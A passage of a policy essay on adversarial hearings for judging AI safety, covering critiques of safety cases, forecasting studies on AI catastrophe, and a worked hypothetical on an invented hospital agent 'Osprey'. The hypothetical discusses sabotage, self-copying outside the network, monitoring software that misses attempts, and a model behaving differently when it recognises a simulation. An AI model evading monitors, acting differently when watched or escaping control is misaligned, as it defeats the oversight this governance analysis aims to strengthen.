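OpenAI has adopted safety cases too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it would require an internal review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. Reviewers inside a company can see evidence that Barrett and colleagues couldn't, but employees who answer to the people planning a release are in a poor position to oppose it. OpenAI could at least choose reviewers who already have doubts, and bring in some from outside.

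Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system, maintain it until the system is scrapped, and use it to identify hazards and change the design. AI researchers mostly use theirs to argue, once a model exists, that it is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests before release are only part of the evidence.

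They also complain that some AI safety cases cite a test result in support of a claim without an argument connecting the two. Such an argument would have to explain, for example, why failing a certain test means that the model couldn't mount a cyberattack. Barrett and colleagues found a similar gap between DeepMind's tests and its conclusions.

A defender of the AI versions could reply that engineers can trace an engine's behaviour to its design, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large AI model, so tests of the finished model are some of the best evidence available. That excuses relying on tests, but it doesn't make them sufficient or excuse leaving out the decisions a developer does control, such as which data to train on, what behaviour to reward, and who can stop a project. An opponent in a hearing should be able to ask for the records of those decisions as well as the final test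 results.

A safety case may also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for encouraging developers to argue for a conclusion instead of gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues think a proper safety case would avoid this by collecting evidence of risk from the start. But the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with decades of practice, so good practice may not be enough unless somebody has a reason to object.

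### Forecasters who couldn't persuade each other

Critics of a safety case argue about one system, but many people disagree about the broader question of whether advanced AI threatens humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, has twice brought together people on both sides of that question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They made predictions alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally in mixed teams. Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. After months of argument, the typical AI expert still thought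 human extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did.

Perhaps the participants hadn't engaged seriously enough with one another, so in 2023 the institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose eleven people who were very concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them read, discuss and forecast together for eight weeks. The table shows the median forecasts in both projects.

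| Forecast | Less worried group | More worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Tournament: AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Collaboration: AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Collaboration: AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Neither side in the collaboration moved much towards the other. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two sides by only about one point.

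The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about the longer term and about how to reason when there is little evidence, including, in effect, who had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought catastrophe was an extraordinary claim that needed strong support, and they expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond. The concerned group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous unless somebody could explain why it wasn't. The two groups didn't differ much about what would happen by 2030. Misunderstanding didn't seem to be the main reason for their disagreement, since each side could follow the other's arguments.

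In their forecasts for the next thousand years, both groups thought severe harm from AI quite likely, which suggests that much of their dispute was about timing and what counts as catastrophe. A legislature deciding whether to lift a ban could find this more useful than the 20-point gap.

These results give little reason to hope that opponents in a hearing will agree on the big question, but a science court doesn't need them to. Mazur and colleagues never expected a court to convert the advocates, and Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges who had no side to defend. Neither project behind these results had such judges, so they tested whether arguments persuade opponents, not whether they inform anyone else. Both also asked about the whole future of AI, a broad question that the 1976 procedure would have broken into smaller claims.

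### How the forecasts have scored

Some of the tournament's shorter-term predictions can now be checked, and most participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The typical superforecaster gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the typical expert gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute scored the tournament that year and found no clear link between how accurate participants had been on short-term questions and how worried they were about catastrophe.

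Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored a more recent set of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Over the previous eighteen months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

These scores weaken the argument that a catastrophe is unlikely because AI will improve slowly. They don't show that the higher estimates of catastrophe were right, because someone who misjudged the speed of progress could still be right that people will manage the result. Superforecasters' records on this subject have also been worse than those of the experts who have a stake in AI, so a court should be careful about appointing superforecasters as judges just because they have no stake and have good records elsewhere.

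### Opponents without a court

None of these challenges had a funded opponent, a neutral judge or a binding result. DeepMind's critics worked about a day a week, and METR investigated Anthropic without payment and was not asked to argue against it. The forecasters could win prizes, but nobody paid them to investigate a particular system and make the best case against it. Nobody independent ruled on the objections, so DeepMind did not have to answer its critics, and Anthropic decided when it had met its own threshold.

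An opponent would not have to cost much by the industry's standards. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, and METR's investigation of Anthropic took about six. A team ten times the size of METR's, working for the same eleven weeks, would have about 25 people. A regulator could afford that for every major system, but the money would achieve far less unless the team had a legal right to see the developer's records and a judge had to respond to its findings.

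## A worked hearing on whether an autonomous AI system is safe

Suppose a legislature has banned general autonomous AI but exempts any system whose developer shows that it is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A developer applies to run a system called Osprey in twelve hospitals for one year. Each hospital would have one copy, which would buy drugs and equipment, pay suppliers, arrange repairs and write whatever software it needed, but wouldn't treat patients. The ban covers Osprey because it could do most other office jobs just as well. Osprey, its developer and every figure about them are invented.

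The developer makes what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, based on three restrictions. A gateway limits what Osprey can reach, software monitors what it does, and staff can switch it off. An opposing advocate, the critic, answers with a risk case.

### Six statements in place of "Osprey is safe"

In the first draft, the developer claims only that Osprey is safe for hospital use. After the two sides exchange some letters, the referee has a list that judges could use.

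| | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 10,000 simulated days of hospital work, Osprey never tried to gain access that nobody had given it. | Fact |
| 2 | Osprey can reach outside computers only through a gateway that carries orders, payments and email. | Fact |
| 3 | The monitoring software catches at least 95 per cent of attempts at sabotage. | Fact, once both sides agree what counts as an attempt |
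| 4 | Staff can stop all twelve copies within five minutes. | Fact |
| 5 | There is less than one chance in 1,000 that, during the year, Osprey will act against its instructions and either kill someone or copy itself outside the hospitals' network. | Forecast, with a limit that the legislature chose |
| 6 | Osprey's ordinary mistakes will do acceptably little harm to patients. | Value choice, hidden in "acceptably" |

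The judges can't rule on the last statement as it stands. The people who buy a hospital's drugs also make mistakes, and some of those mistakes harm patients. The legislature might require Osprey to do no more harm than these buyers do, or at most half as much, or it might weigh the harm against the benefit of fewer shortages. Once the legislature picks a standard, the statement becomes a forecast. Suppose it picks the first, and the developer supports the forecast with a trial in which staff checked each of Osprey's orders before sending it.

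The forecast about sabotage and escape is harder to support, because it doesn't follow from the four facts. If the monitoring software misses one attempt in twenty, and a missed attempt always succeeds, the risk stays below one in 1,000 only if the chance that Osprey makes an attempt during the year is below one in 50. The developer's control argument therefore depends on an unstated claim about Osprey's trustworthiness, and the critic should make the developer state it.

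The simulated days don't establish that claim. Twelve copies working every day for a year would do 4,380 days of work. With 95 per cent confidence, 10,000 simulated days without an attempt rule out only rates above about three attempts per 10,000 days, which would still allow an average of about 1.3 attempts over the year in the hospitals. To show that the chance of an attempt in that year is at most one in 50, the developer would need about 660,000 simulated days without one. It could run thousands of copies at once to simulate that many, but the critic would reply that Osprey may be able to tell a simulation from a hospital.

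### What the critic can see

The critic's access changes what the judges learn about the monitoring software. If she can only read the developer's documents, she finds that the developer's engineers planted 100 sabotage attempts and the software caught 97. She can fairly object that the test is small, because software that catches just under 95 per cent of attempts would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The judges would have to call the statement unsettled. If the software caught the same share of another 300 attempts, that would settle it in the developer's favour.

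If she can use the system itself, she writes 50 attempts of her own, and the software misses nine. Software that caught 95 per cent of such attempts would miss nine or more in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, so the judges reject the statement. The developer might object that her attempts were cleverer than anything Osprey would try, and the judges would need evidence about that too. But if the software catches only 82 per cent of real attempts, the chance that Osprey makes one has to be below one in 180, rather than one in 50.

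One reason to limit the critic's access is that anyone who can reach the model might steal it or let it out. Another is that she might later work for a competitor. She could do her tests on the developer's premises, using a copy with no outside connection. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the head of a new federal department complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). A court needs only enough access for a few named people to test the statements on the list. If the judges hear confidential evidence in a closed session, the critic should attend too, under a secrecy agreement.

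### Who pays her

The easiest arrangement is for the developer to hire its own examiner. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn of 2026 would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The fee rule doesn't prevent this, because a developer can still decide whom to hire next year.

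The government could employ the critics instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry, because there are only about five leading AI companies to examine. But a health ministry that hopes Osprey will save money may not want its own employees to argue against it.

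Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop the idea of licensed private verifiers, defends them in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She points out that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe, and expects a private industry to attract the money and talent to find out. That is a good reason to pay private firms to develop tests. It is less relevant to who should oppose Osprey, because the critic, unlike a verifier, doesn't have to be fair to both sides.

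A levy on all applicants would avoid most of these problems. The court would collect the money and choose the critic from competing proposals, as the 1976 task force intended, and it could favour teams that already doubted the system. The critic may still attack a safe application, because that is her job. The court can limit the damage by making her rank her objections and by publishing how many the judges upheld, so that future courts can check her record before hiring her again.

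### Scientists or citizens as judges

If the court follows the 1976 plan and takes its judges from adjacent fields, it might appoint a computer-security engineer, a statistician and a specialist in hospital safety. They could assess the gateway, the monitoring tests and the ordinary mistakes. They would know much less about whether an AI system can recognise a simulation, which the main forecast depends on.

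AI researchers know more about that, but many of them have worked for the developer or a rival, or have taken a public position on the ban. The court could call a few as its own witnesses, let both sides question them, and leave the ruling to the others. This is roughly how courts used the neutral scientists in the breast implant cases.

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would replace the scientific judges with a jury of randomly chosen citizens. In an interview with Undark, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she keeps Kantrowitz's idea of having scientists argue opposing cases and question each other in public. But her jury would choose between two policies, such as a strict and a less strict lockdown during a pandemic, and jurors would bring their own political beliefs. She thinks people can't sensibly debate the science apart from its use, and she finds a court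 made up only of scientists elitist.

Pamuk also argues against consensus panels. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials were unanimous that masks didn't help, although scientists were debating the question among themselves. When the advice changed in April 2020, many people didn't trust the new advice. She concedes that public disagreement might make people trust scientists less, but it also shows how far the disagreement extends. People who watched scientists argue about masks would have noticed that none of them called vaccines hugely dangerous.

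A citizen jury suits part of the Osprey case well, because the people who use the hospitals have a better claim than the judges to decide how much risk patients should bear from a machine, and whether to compare it with human staff. But jurors who have never worked out a margin of error could mistake 97 successes in 100 tests for proof. Pamuk agrees that her court would need better scientific literacy, though she doesn't think jurors would need a PhD. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, members of the public also gave more votes to advocates who used rhetorical tricks.

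A vote between two policies also hides the jurors' reasons. If the jury votes to keep Osprey switched off, the developer can't tell whether the jurors want better monitoring or dislike the idea of a machine buying drugs. It would be better to have a citizen jury learn what Osprey is for and decide, before the hearing, how much risk to tolerate. Scientists would then judge whether the system stays within that limit. Pamuk would probably object that this brings back Kantrowitz's division between facts and values. It does, but citizens rather than officials would at least set the limit and decide what the judges compare Osprey with.

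### Should the judges run their own tests?

The most informative test would put Osprey in a simulation that it takes for a real hospital, because it might behave differently there. Neither side may want to run this test. The developer is afraid that Osprey would do badly. The critic can already win by pointing out that nobody has run the test, and she would lose that argument if Osprey did well. If neither side runs it, judges who have no power to order tests will never see the result.

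*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes courts inside AI companies to interpret the written rules that govern a model's behaviour. The judges would investigate for themselves, because adversarial litigation is formal and burdensome. That seems reasonable for interpreting a company's own rules, where nobody needs to extract evidence from an unwilling party. In the Osprey case, the judges need both their own investigation and an adversarial hearing, because the critic found nine failures that a busy judge might not have looked for.

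Judges who design a test may become attached to it. They could instead order the test, describe what they want to know, and have an outside laboratory design and run it. Both sides would comment on the method before the test and on the result afterwards.

### When the judges can't tell

The judges uphold the statements about the simulated days, the gateway, the off switch and ordinary mistakes. They reject the one about the monitoring software. They report that the evidence doesn't support a ruling on the forecast about sabotage and escape, because the laboratory couldn't establish whether Osprey recognised that it was in a simulation.

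That puts Osprey in the aspartame board's grey area. Osprey stays off because the ban requires the developer to show that the risk is below one in 1,000. If the government had to show that the risk was above that limit, Osprey could start work.

The judges should also say what would change their finding, such as a better test of whether Osprey recognises simulations. Before clearing Osprey on the condition that a person approves every large payment, they should give the critic a chance to test that restriction.

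A legislature that dislikes inconclusive findings could require every judge to state a probability. Suppose five judges, working separately, put the risk at one in 20,000, one in 5,000, one in 2,000, one in 500 and one in 50. Three are below the limit of one in 1,000, so a majority vote clears Osprey. But the average of the five figures is about one in 220, more than four times the limit. The average is the right figure if the legislature cares about expected harm and trusts the judges equally, but it gives one very worried judge something close to a veto, while a majority vote ignores how worried she is. The legislature has to choose between these rules in advance, and the choice can matter as much as the burden of proof.

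### Two burdens of proof in Congress

US Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

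Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, takes the opposite approach. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

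The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. Hashim adds that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

If a regulator under the MONITOR Act required applicants to show that they met its standard, the unsettled forecast would keep Osprey out of the hospitals. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the Commerce Department would almost certainly lose its case. It could show that the monitoring software misses nearly a fifth of the critic's attempts, but not that Osprey is about to escape, or that more than 50 people would be hurt if it did. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety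 Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), none of the incidents that AI companies disclosed over the summer appears to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A rule with those thresholds might not have covered any of them.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument that the government should bear some burden of proof. In June, within days of the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, the government ordered the company to cut off access to it and, by Hadfield's account, showed almost none of its evidence. Officials could use a power like that against a company they disliked. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but not one so strict that nobody ever used the power. He compared it to how the law handles urgent dangers at work or from chemicals.

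The comparison with workplace safety law doesn't help Anthropic much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that this law lets the government get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. He wants officials to be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards, mainly because some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent. He also expects the government to rely on an evaluator the company chose for information about what happens inside the company, which would make the government's case harder to prove.

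A science court could handle the second half of that arrangement. Officials could stop a system for, say, sixty days while the judges heard the evidence, and the order would lapse unless the judges found a stated level of risk. This would protect the developer from an indefinite ban based on thin evidence. It would help less if the judges again reported that they couldn't tell how risky the system was, so the law would still have to specify what happens after the sixty days in that case.

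Neither proposal would create a full science court. Anthropic's draft provides for opposing parties but leaves the decision to a federal district judge in Washington, who would normally have no scientific training. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as relying on technical examiners and do not mention an advocate assigned to argue against approval.

None of this was law on 4 December 2026. Anthropic had promised to rewrite its draft's provisions on state law, and Cimino welcomed further discussion of the standard for blocking a model. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills, not including Anthropic's draft. They were the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act with no binding federal safety standards, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block unacceptably dangerous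 models, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The price of each mistake

A legislature that had to choose between two hearing procedures would want to know how often each one was wrong. The following figures are invented. Suppose that 70 per cent of the systems developers apply to run are safe. Procedure A clears 90 per cent of the safe systems and 15 per cent of the unsafe ones. Procedure B is stricter and clears 70 per cent and 5 per cent. For every 1,000 applications, the results are:

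| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems cleared (of 700) | 630 | 490 |
| Safe systems kept off (wrongful retention) | 70 | 210 |
| Unsafe systems cleared (wrongful clearance, of 300) | 45 | 15 |
| Unsafe systems kept off | 255 | 285 |
| Chance that a cleared system is safe | 630/675 = 93% | 490/505 = 97% |

The procedures are less alike than they look in the last row. B clears a third as many unsafe systems as A and keeps three times as many safe ones switched off.

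Suppose a wrongful retention does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful clearance does *c* units. The mistakes under A then do 45*c* + 70 units of harm, and those under B do 15*c* + 210. B does less harm when 30*c* is more than 140, or when *c* is more than about 4.7. The legislature should therefore choose B if clearing an unsafe system is ten times as bad as keeping a safe one off, and A if it is only three times as bad.

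For Osprey, a wrongful retention means that twelve hospitals keep buying drugs as they do now for another year. A wrongful clearance might mean several deaths, or a system that copies itself to computers nobody can find. Most people would therefore put *c* far above 4.7. They might put it much lower for a system whose worst failure would be to waste money.

The threshold also depends on the share of applicants that are safe, *s*. B is better when *c* is more than 2*s*/(1 − *s*). The threshold is 18 if nine applicants in ten are safe, and 2 if half are. Nobody knows the real share, and the procedure would affect it, because a developer with doubts about its own system is less likely to apply to a strict court.

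Developers may also apply again after a refusal. If B's mistakes were independent from one hearing to the next, two attempts would clear 91 per cent of safe systems and just under 10 per cent of unsafe ones. Both figures are better than those for a single hearing under A. But five attempts would clear 23 per cent of unsafe systems. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because similar judges reading the same evidence would often repeat them. A court should therefore require new evidence for a second application and count the earlier refusal against it.

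No study has measured these rates for either a science court or a consensus panel, so nobody knows which is more like A and which is more like B. Real hearings are unlikely to provide the answer. Researchers would need to put roughly 140 systems they knew to be unsafe through each procedure to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between clearing 15 per cent of them and clearing 5 per cent. They could do that only with small systems in which they had planted the faults themselves.
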